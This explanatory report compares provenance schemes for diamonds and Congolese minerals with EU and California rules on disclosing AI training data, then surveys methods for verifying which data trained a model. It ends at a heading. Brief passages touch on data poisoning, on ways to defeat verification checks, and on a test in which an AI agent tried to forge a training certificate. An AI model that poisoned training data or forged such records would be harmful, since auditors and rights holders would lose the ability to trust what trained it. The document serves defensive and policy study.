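The most favourable evidence concerns diamonds. In *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, Binzel, Fehr and Link found that armed conflict in Africa fell in areas likely to have river diamonds, relative to other areas, after the Kimberley Process began certifying diamonds. They used geology to predict where rivers would have deposited diamonds. Rebels can easily exploit these deposits because people can mine them with shovels and sieves, whereas a deep mine needs heavy machinery and investors.

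Geological predictions are useful here because war affects which mines people open and record, but not where ancient rivers left gravel. However, if the peace settlements of 2002 calmed diamond fields more than other places, some of the apparent effect of certification could be due to those settlements. The study is still better evidence for the scheme than the fall in conflict diamonds' market share, because it measures violence directly and has a comparison group.

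The studies of section 1502 point to the opposite conclusion. In September 2010, two months after the law passed, Congo's president banned small-scale mining in the eastern provinces for six months. When the ban ended, international buyers refused untagged ore, and few mines in the region had tags. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) used household surveys, in which mothers reported their children's births and deaths, to compare changes in infant mortality near the affected mines with changes elsewhere. Its most conservative estimate was that deaths before the age of one rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, an increase of 143 per cent. The paper suggests that mothers lost the income they had used to pay for health care.

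The increase is surprisingly large, and the exact figure is uncertain. The surveys were not designed to study mining villages, and their organisers shift each village's coordinates by a few kilometres to protect privacy, which makes it harder to tell which villages are near a mine. The study also can't fully separate the effects of the American law from those of the president's ban, although both removed the same income.

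Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that armed groups looted civilians more often after the law. Their explanation is that a militia that taxes a mine every week has some reason to keep the miners alive and working, but when the mine stops paying, the militia can rob villages or fight for a different mine.

Gold was the obvious alternative because small amounts are valuable and easy to smuggle, and buyers rarely insisted on tags for it. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) extended the analysis to 2015 and found that the early harm had not faded. It estimated that, in a territory with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44 per cent, looting by 51 per cent and violence against civilians by 28 per cent, compared with average levels before the law.

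The GAO's 2024 final report found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It associated the rule with a spread of violence around small-scale gold mines and found no change in the number of violent events in neighbouring countries.

### Why the findings differ

The Kimberley Process required governments to stop uncertified diamonds at the border but let certified ones through. Section 1502 instead required American companies to ask where their minerals came from, and the easiest way to avoid an embarrassing answer was to stop buying from the region. Studies of its first years therefore measure the effect of buyers suddenly withdrawing more than the effect of a working tagging system. In some places, rebels who lost diamond income also had fewer good substitutes than Congolese militias, who could turn to gold.

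A study can also overstate a rule's benefits if it compares the regulated area with one to which violence has moved. Suppose a tin district and a gold district each have 50 violent incidents a year, and a new rule drives a militia from the tin district to the gold district, moving ten incidents there. The tin district now has 40 and the gold district 60. A researcher who uses the gold district as the comparison group would conclude that the rule prevented 20 incidents in the tin district, although the total is still 100. Stoop and colleagues avoid this mistake by estimating the effect on gold areas separately. Evaluators of other origin rules should likewise examine the places and goods to which the trade might move.

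### Who paid when buyers left

Phone makers that stopped buying Congolese tantalum could get it from Australia or Brazil, and their reporting costs were small relative to their revenue. Small-scale miners, such as those in South Kivu, had no comparable alternative. They lost their customers because their mines had no tags, whether or not an armed group had ever taken a share of their earnings. In 2014, about 70 Congolese and foreign experts warned in an open letter that the campaign against conflict minerals was marginalizing miners further. Some miners sold to smugglers at lower prices, and others switched to mining gold.

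The embargo on the Central African Republic caused a similar problem. Honest exporters lost their legal market for up to eleven years, while smugglers could still mix stones into parcels from neighbouring countries. Bin Sulayem defends the 2024 decision to lift the embargo, arguing that monitored legal trade is better than smuggling. IPIS replies that the country's certified exports now include diamonds traded by the Russian mercenary group Wagner, whose business the definition doesn't cover. Reopening the market gave diggers a legal buyer again, but it also meant certifying stones that many customers would refuse if they knew who had sold them.

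## What must AI developers disclose about training data, and what have they disclosed?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains the most detailed rule on the origin of AI training data. Article 53(1)(d) requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The rule also covers models that anyone may download for free.

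Developers must fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), a six-page form in three parts. In the first part, the developer names itself and the model and gives the amount of text, images, audio and video within broad ranges. The second part covers the sources: public datasets, private datasets, pages scraped from the web, data from the developer's own users, synthetic data (material that an AI model generated) and any other sources. In the third part, the developer explains how it respected rights holders who had opted out of data mining and how it removed illegal content.

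### What may stay general

The form requires more detail about some sources than others. A developer must name each large dataset but may describe smaller ones together, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*. If it scraped websites, it must name its crawlers (the programs that collect the pages), say when it collected the pages and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so any that scraped 20,000 domains or more list 1,000.

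Developers do not have to list individual works. The list of websites covers only the top tenth by amount of content taken, so a photographer whose website is missing cannot tell whether the developer never visited it or took too little for it to be listed.

The rule for private datasets is looser still. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, if a developer got a private dataset from a third party and the rights holders had not commercially licensed it, the developer must name it only if its existence is publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough. The European Commission says it varied the level of detail to protect trade secrets. But this means the form requires the least detail about collections that data brokers assembled without licences, which are the most likely to contain material whose owners would object to its use.

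In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank Open Future criticizes the Commission for replacing exact training data sizes with ranges. Open Future had drafted a stricter disclosure form of its own.

### Older models and derived models

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot fill them. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

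A company that fine-tunes another developer's model, and changes it enough to count as the provider of a new one, has to report only the data it added and name the original model. Pinsent Masons says that companies that distil a model also have to disclose only a limited amount. The fine-tuning rule is reasonable, because a hospital group that trains a downloaded model on medical notes cannot find out what data the original developer used. But readers then have to look up the original model's summary, which may not exist yet. If the hospital group started from a model released in June 2025, its own summary could be complete while the original developer still had until August 2027 to describe nearly all of the data.

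### California's twelve topics

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, covering twelve listed topics. It exempts systems used only for security, aircraft operation or national defence.

| Topic | European summary | California summary |
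|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of the large public ones | "Sources or owners", at a high level |
| Websites | Top 10 per cent of scraped domains | No list |
| Copyright | How the developer handled opt-outs | Whether any of the data is protected |
| Users | Whether their data was used, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Synthetic data | Whether it was used, and which models produced it | Whether it was used |
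| Fine-tuned models | Only the added data, plus the original's name | A new summary after any substantial modification |

Some of the answers California requires reveal almost nothing. Most text on the web is copyrighted, so any developer that trained on web pages must answer yes when asked whether its data includes copyrighted material. Naming the datasets' "sources or owners" could reveal much more, but the law requires only a "high-level" summary and does not define the term. Sokhansanj (2026) noted in January, in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance either. The law also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law on unfair competition.

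OpenAI's California disclosure covers all its systems together. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes it as a list of broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, with a note that collection began around 2018.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief disclosure the next day. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal found that xAI had written about AI companies in general and had not identified any unusual dataset or cleaning method of its own.

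Bernal took the free-speech argument more seriously. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, but not the likelihood required for an injunction. He left open whether California demands more disclosure than it needs. American companies have won on similar grounds before, when an appeals court struck down the label required by the conflict minerals rule. California's position is somewhat stronger because its law requires facts about a product, not a morally charged phrase.

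An appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law, arguing that without it a few large companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

Vague disclosures have helped California in this dispute. Sokhansanj points out that if the state accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would give away anything valuable. But an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings would learn little from such a statement.

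### Grading the European summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been collecting and grading the European summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which divides the form into 242 items. An evaluator gives each item 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear, then weights the score by the item's importance. Items that don't apply are not counted, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving out details about it.

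The items add up to two grades. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

The grades are approximate. One researcher scored each of the first summaries and another checked the scores, which is less rigorous than having both score them independently. The totals are also hard to reproduce. Blankvoort and colleagues describe a summary's total as the average of its section scores. For Bielik, a Polish model, the section scores for usefulness average about 83 per cent, but the published total is 71 per cent.

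A more serious limitation is that the evaluators see only the summary, not the training data. Bria, which makes image models, declared that it had trained one of them only on licensed data. This left few details to supply, and the summary scored 87 per cent for transparency and 95 per cent for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues give no reason to doubt Bria, but a developer that made the same declaration falsely would have earned the same grades.

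### What the lab found

In January 2026 the researchers found five documents to assess, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, and 20 models without a summary that the lab thought they needed. The lab's later tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. Developers have published many more summaries, but new models have also appeared, and the share missing has changed little, from 34 to 37 per cent.

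These shares are rough, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of models without summaries preliminary. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna without adding much, it may not have to publish a separate one. But the list omits models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, whose summaries the lab could not find in August, so the true number of models without summaries may be higher.

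| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
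| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The projects at the top of the table are open ones that set out to document their data. They also had an easier task, because a project that trains mostly on public datasets can name them and has no conversations from millions of chatbot users to account for. Publishing a model's weights is not enough to earn a good grade. Anyone can download Phi-4, but Microsoft responded to the form's question about data sources by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

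Even so, the big developers left out information that would have been easy to supply. Most say they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages published in dated releases, but don't say which release they used. In August the lab found no developer that had named the websites it crawled, although the form has a field for them. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this in its summaries. Mistral had not named its crawlers, so website owners would not have known which ones to block.

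The wording is also sometimes evasive. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which would be true even if it had never used that method.

### Why developers disclose so little

xAI has given the fullest public explanation. Its complaint calls training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and it told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for an unusual archive or a clever filtering method. It is less convincing for a list of popular websites, since xAI itself concedes that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use".

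Lawsuits are probably a stronger motive for secrecy. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that copyright litigation has rewarded developers for keeping quiet. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The AI Act's maximum fine for failing to publish a summary is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is less than Anthropic's settlement for any company with turnover below $50 billion. A developer with something to hide could therefore rationally prefer the fine to disclosure, and might avoid the fine by publishing a vague summary.

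Developers could also cite security, because an attacker could use a list of sources to choose where to plant harmful text. This may justify keeping a small, obscure source secret, but it is a poor reason to omit Wikipedia or Reddit, which any attacker would try first.

Few developers have answered the criticism publicly. Blankvoort and colleagues report that in January 2026, six months after the form was published, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv they were working on understanding the requirements, and that Mistral did not reply. Their paper, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), argues that well-funded companies can surely manage what small teams have already done. The paper is right about the workload, but a small team that used public datasets risked much less by listing them than a large company would by disclosing its own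 sources.

Orr doubts that longer lists would achieve much, because they would not explain why a developer chose its data or what determines which pages its crawlers collect first. Those choices matter a great deal to someone studying bias, but an author who wants to be paid mainly needs to know whether the data included her book.

### Voluntary labels

Much training data passes through several people or organizations before it reaches a developer, so a developer's summary of the data can be only as good as the records that came with it. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has written a standard for such records, and the standards body OASIS is now developing it further. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists eight areas the standard covers: where the data originated, what has happened to it since, legal rights, privacy, age, type, intended use and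 restrictions. Each dataset also gets a unique identifier and a named issuer.

A common format lets a buyer's software combine records from hundreds of suppliers and flag any that list no licence. It does not ensure that the records are true, since a supplier that scraped a news site without permission can still enter "licensed".

Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, goes further and certifies models. A developer qualifies if all its training data is licensed for that purpose, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain or owned by the developer. The developer must also keep records of the data it used and have a process for checking rights. Fairly Trained reviews the developer's written account and can withdraw the certificate if the account proves false. This review is more like an audit of paperwork than an inspection of a mine. Most applicants are companies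 that already license their data and want credit for it.

### Licences that go missing

Licence labels on public datasets are often missing or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators. It found that on popular hosting sites the licence was missing for over 70 per cent of datasets, and over 50 per cent of licence categories were wrong. Often the person who uploaded a copy had left the licence field blank or chosen a more permissive licence than the creator had granted.

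Later audits have followed licences further, from datasets to models and the applications that use them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) covered 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and software on GitHub that used the models. In just over a third of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developer dropped a restrictive condition by adopting a more permissive licence.

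*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined datasets and models labelled as allowing nearly unrestricted use. Licences of this kind still require copies of the work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Only seven of 462 items from 15 prominent organisations had both, and none of the seven was among Google's 116 items or Meta's 133.

These audits measured different things, so they cannot show whether labelling has improved since 2023. A missing notice is also a much smaller fault than a false licence, and usually results from carelessness. But a developer that copies licence information from a hosting site into its European summary may be repeating someone else's mistake in good faith.

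### Which fields could an outsider check?

An outsider can compare a few fields in the European summary with records the developer does not control, as investigators did with fuels and minerals.

| Field | Who could check it | What the check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Named public dataset, with its version | Anyone who can download or search it | Whether a particular page or book is in the dataset |
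| Crawler names and collection dates | Website owners, from their server logs | Visits by an undeclared crawler or outside the stated period |
| Scraped domains | Owners of large websites | Heavy crawling of a site missing from the list |
| Commercial licences | The companies that sold them | A deal that the developer failed to mention |
| Models that produced synthetic data | The companies that run those models | Heavy use by a developer that did not name the model |
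| Private datasets in general terms | Nobody, without a leak or a court order | – |
| Total size of the data | Nobody, unless all of it is public | – |
| Removal of illegal content | Nobody, unless the data is public | – |

Server logs are the most promising of these records because the developer cannot edit them. A single website owner can prove little from them, since the same crawler may collect pages for both search and training, and a dishonest developer can disguise its crawler as an ordinary browser. Companies such as Cloudflare, which handle traffic for a large share of the web, could compare a developer's list of domains with crawler visits to millions of sites.

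None of these checks can confirm that the list is complete. Finding an omitted dataset requires evidence from the model or from the developer's training records.

The Commission could still make the summaries more useful by requiring developers to name the Common Crawl release they used. A website owner could then search that release's public index for her own pages. Naming the release takes one line and reveals little to competitors, who can download the same archive.

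## Can a developer prove which data a model was trained on?

A dataset that a developer leaves out of its disclosure is harder to find in the finished model than in records of the training run, because training mixes data sources even more thoroughly than a refinery mixes crude oil.

A training program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and takes them in batches. It uses each batch to adjust the weights. In symbols, one update is

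(θ′, *s*′) = *f*(θ, *s*, *d*),

where θ is the model's weights, *d* is the batch, *s* is the running information that helps the program choose the size of each adjustment, and *f* is the update procedure. The next batch starts from the altered weights θ′, so its effect depends on every batch before it, and later batches partly overwrite what earlier ones did. No weight belongs to a particular book. In principle, more than one dataset can also lead to the same weights, so finding a dataset that fits the model does not prove that the developer used it.

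### Testing the finished model

Membership inference means estimating, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in its training data. Training lowers a model's error in predicting the texts it sees, so the simplest test flags a text if the model's error on it is below some threshold. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this test produces many false positives because some texts are easy for any model to predict. The test might flag a standard legal notice even if the model had never seen that copy. Better tests correct for how easy a text is to predict. One of them, Zlib, compares the model's error with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

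Many earlier evaluations made these tests look better than they were. They often compared old Wikipedia articles that a model had seen with recent ones it had not, so a test could succeed by detecting only the articles' age. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, avoided this problem by using OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. They matched seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, and removed unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. As a check, they gave the texts to a program with no access to the model, and it could not tell the two groups apart.

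Shi and colleagues then tried 18 membership inference methods on models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUC of 1. The best methods, which included Zlib, one of the simplest, averaged 0.68. Zlib's AUC rose from 0.63 on the smallest model to 0.70 on the 13-billion-weight model, but only to 0.72 on the largest. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other material.

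A court or regulator would want a test that rarely leads to false accusations, and a test with an AUC of 0.68 is of limited use for that purpose. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width. If an investigator sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen texts, it will catch only about 5 per cent of the texts the developer used.

The signal is weak partly because a model may see a document only once or twice among trillions of tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that natural language is full of near-duplicates, which make it unclear what counts as having trained on a document. For example, a developer that never downloaded a novel may have downloaded reviews that quote it at length.

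Publishers could combine weak scores from thousands of articles to get stronger evidence than a single author has. But they would need a comparison group of similar articles that the model was definitely not trained on. A poorly matched group can ruin the test. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, some methods' AUCs moved by as much as 0.42. Publishers would also need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which a company can withhold.

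None of this helps an author who refused permission and wants confirmation that her book was left out. At the threshold in the example, the test would miss about 95 per cent of the texts the developer used, so a low score is almost no evidence that her book was not used.

Data suppliers could make the use of their data easier to detect by planting markers in it. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a public trust that would plant prompts with secret answers in training data before licensing it. A model that gives the secret answers has probably trained on the trust's data. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether such markers can be hidden from developers, learned by models in one pass, and harmless to performance. Even a perfect marker would show only that a developer used the trust's data, not that it used no other data.

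### Signing a statement about the data

Software companies already sign records of how they build their programs, and AI developers can do the same for models. A common format is in-toto, an open framework for signing a record of each step in a production process. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training record could contain, including the versions and hashes of the datasets, the code, the settings, the type of chip and the start and end times. The signature ties the record to the hash of the finished model, so a buyer can confirm that the record is about the exact file she downloaded. Tan and colleagues suggest that companies check these records automatically before letting a model into their systems, and quarantine any model with missing evidence. They acknowledge that this depends on developers adopting the practice.

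A signature also shows who made the statement but, like a hash, it does not show whether the list of datasets is accurate.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform from Ghent University that tries to solve this by creating the record itself, rather than leaving it to the developer. The developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings. The platform then trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Producing the record took less than 0.4 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

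The main drawback is that developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to tamper with the record. The prototype also supports only simple models that sort data into categories or predict numbers. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a cloud version backed by a government consumer protection agency, but a leading AI company seems unlikely to hand over its most valuable training runs on those terms. Special chips that isolate a program from the computer's owner could allow more flexibility, but buyers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

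The platform also does not judge the data. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that well-formed but poisoned or biased data "will evade detection".

### Retraining a sample

An auditor could check a developer's statement by training the model again, but that would cost as much as the original run. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called proof of learning, meant to show that a developer had done the work of training a model. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the auditor confirms that the initial weights look random, then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and retrains from the earlier one in each pair. The auditor rejects the proof if the result is too far from the later checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips do not round numbers identically every time.

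In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder goal, which they called proof of training data. The developer must convince an auditor that the stated data produced the model. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a seed, a number that determines the output of a random-number generator. The seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would give a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily invent a more respectable dataset later and claim that it produced the same checkpoints.

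After training, the developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor recomputes the seed and then looks for signs of memorisation. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average error on held-out text) − (error on *d*).

Researchers have found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. If the developer's account of the training data is true, this effect should be strongest for each stretch of data at the checkpoint that immediately follows it. The auditor can test this on a small sample of the data and rerun the training on any stretch that looks suspicious.

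Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Sampling 1 per cent of the data was enough to see the pattern. They estimated that their new tests would take 1.3 per cent as much computation as training, excluding any retraining. The memorisation test could reveal that a developer had skipped some of the data it declared, but not that it had added undeclared data, because the auditor would not know which texts to test. Retraining could reveal such additions, but the procedure could miss small ones, and Choi and colleagues said that it could not yet detect copyright violations.

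Two other limits matter more now than they did in 2023. The developer has to show the auditor its data, weights and code, which are often its most valuable secrets. The procedure also does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and this data does not yet exist when the developer has to compute the seed. Researchers have also found ways to defeat some checks of this kind, and the newer methods have had little testing against deliberate attempts to cheat.

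### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. To prove which data it used, a developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the dataset without disclosing it. The developer then proves that each update to the model's weights was computed correctly from the committed data and the previous weights.

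*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning under a policy on which data is allowed. If the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update or changes a setting, the proof fails, except with negligible probability. The auditor sees neither the examples nor the calculations made from them. The training method is less private because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, the public checking procedure essentially contains it, although many developers regard it as a trade secret.

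This is a much stronger guarantee than retraining a sample, because it covers every update. The difficulty is the cost.

| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training update of an image model with 10 million weights | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning update of a language model with 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished language model with 1.1–1.5 billion weights on an auditor's texts | 41–59 seconds |

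VeriLoRA is faster than Kaizen, even with larger models, partly because it covers a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. Proving an update still takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates would need between 34 and 69 hours of proving. Training from scratch would take much longer to prove. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 updates, and at Kaizen's speed, one machine would need six months to prove that many, even for a model with less than a tenth of GPT-2's weights.

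Xia and colleagues give several reasons why producing a proof takes so much computing. AI chips are fast because they multiply short, imprecise numbers, whereas a proof needs exact arithmetic, often on numbers 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning update of a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software has to work through the model a layer at a time. Checking a finished proof usually takes seconds at most.

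The third system in the table, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of the computation by proving only how well the finished model predicts some test texts. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, and so cannot swap in a different model for the test. An auditor could use the prediction error for membership inference, but proving that the error was calculated correctly does not make it stronger evidence that a text was in the training data. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

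### Training Witnesses

The most practical method so far records every update but checks only a random few. Liu and Sharma (2026) present it in *Training Witnesses*. A recorder program runs beside the training program on the developer's computers and builds a certificate as training proceeds. For each update, it works as follows:

1. The recorder takes a fingerprint of the weights and of the running information *s*, and hashes the batch of data.
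2. The training program carries out the update, and the recorder fingerprints the new weights and the new *s*.
3. The recorder uses these entries and a secret key to calculate a random number, which decides whether it will replay the update.
4. If so, it restores the earlier values, runs the declared update procedure on the recorded batch, and compares the result with what the training program produced.
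5. It signs the entries, links them by hash to the previous record, and discards the signing key.

The recorder decides whether to check only after the result is fixed, so a developer cannot find out whether it will be checked and then choose whether to cheat. The developer also cannot keep restarting the run until the outcome is favorable, because each run has a single-use number and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

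Each recorded update must start with the same weights that the previous one ended with, so extra training between two recorded updates would create a mismatch. When the developer releases a model, an auditor can calculate the fingerprint of its weights and look for it in the certificate.

Earlier systems were slow because they repeatedly saved or hashed all the weights. Liu and Sharma's recorder multiplies each table of weights by a much narrower table, *Q*, and hashes the small result to make a fingerprint. A change δ to one row of weights leaves the fingerprint unchanged only if δ*Q* = 0, which requires changing at least *l* + 1 weights in that row, where *l* is the number of columns in *Q*. A change to only a few weights therefore always alters the fingerprint, and a change to more weights is easier to find by spot checks.

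### Looking up a book

The recorder also hashes every short run of consecutive tokens in each batch. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel can have her text hashed in the same way and search the certificate for matches. The search shows whether a passage was in the recorded data, and the chain and the replays are evidence that the developer used no other data.

Neither membership inference nor the European disclosure form can provide that second answer. It applies only to exact wording, so a paraphrase or translation counts as a different text.

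The certificate does not reveal the training method, but how much an outsider can verify still depends on how open the developer is. Liu and Sharma say their system can support both inclusion and exclusion checks if the data and weights are open, but only inclusion checks if the developer releases just the weights. A company that keeps both secret, as most leading developers do with their best models, would have to give an auditor access.

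Liu and Sharma tested the system by substituting, adding and removing training texts at points spread evenly through training, while the recorder replayed 1 per cent of updates. When they changed as much text as earlier research suggests is enough to poison a model, the recorder almost always detected the tampering. Detection rates closely matched those the theory predicted. In the same comparison, the statistical tests from 2023 did not reliably detect added data.

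They ran the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. That overhead would be expensive for a company that spends $100 million on a training run, but it is tiny compared with the thousandfold overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

These timings come from short stretches of training on two chips. The overhead grew fairly predictably with the size of the model, but a test this small cannot show what the overhead would be on the thousands of chips that train the largest models. Liu and Sharma describe the system as ready for academic and open-weight projects, which is fair given their results. They have also set up a public website where researchers can submit runs for verification.

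### What replaying 1 per cent can catch

Suppose a developer trains on undeclared data in *k* updates and enters false batches in the record for them. If the recorder replays each update with probability *p* and recognises every false one it replays, the chance of catching the developer at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the same sampling formula as for restaurant declarations. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent, for 300 false updates, and under 10 per cent for 10 false updates.

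| False updates | Recorder replays 1% | Recorder replays 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

For a given number of false updates, the recorder's chance of catching at least one does not depend on the length of the run. If 300 updates in a run of a million are false, or 0.03 per cent, the chance is still 95 per cent. A restaurant auditor who made 50 visits would have almost no chance of finding fraud that rare. The recorder does better because it replays a fixed share of the updates, which is about 10,000 in this case.

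Each update in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used about 490,000 tokens, so ten updates would hold nearly 5 million, roughly the length of 40 novels. Replaying 1 per cent of the run could be enough for a regulator looking for a pirated library of a million books, but not for an author looking for her own book. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten false updates, the recorder would have to replay about 26 per cent of the run, and the cost would rise accordingly.

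The table is also somewhat optimistic, because the mathematical guarantee in *Training Witnesses* is weaker for changes that the fingerprint does not register.

### What the auditor has to trust

The auditor in *Training Witnesses* has to trust the recorder, which runs on the trainer's own machines, although the paper's subtitle promises trust in the training "without trusting the trainer". The formal security argument assumes a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly. To save time, the working version instead uses a program that is deliberately hard to read, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter it, copy its code or imitate it. They did not commission a professional security audit, but they asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. That is mildly reassuring, but a company that wanted to avoid a billion-dollar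 lawsuit could try for much longer.

The auditor also needs the starting weights. This is simple when a developer trains from scratch, because the weights begin as random numbers. A certificate for a fine-tuned model covers only the new training. If the original developer used pirated books, even a flawless record of the fine-tuning would not show this. The European summaries have the same omission. Fixing it would require a certificate for the original model or a test of where the fine-tuned model came from.

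The update procedure must also have a size limit, because a procedure that contained its own store of text could teach the model things that never appeared in a recorded batch. The recorder saves the procedure as a self-contained program, measures its size and signs it. The auditor does not need to see the program's details, but does need to know that it is too small to hold a large collection of text.

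Even a perfect certificate covers only the model that the developer submitted, and customers might be using a different one. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the hash of the verified weights to the cloud company that runs the model, which would refuse to run any other weights. They see little that an auditor can do if the developer runs the model on its own computers and nobody else has the weights.

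### Before the first hash

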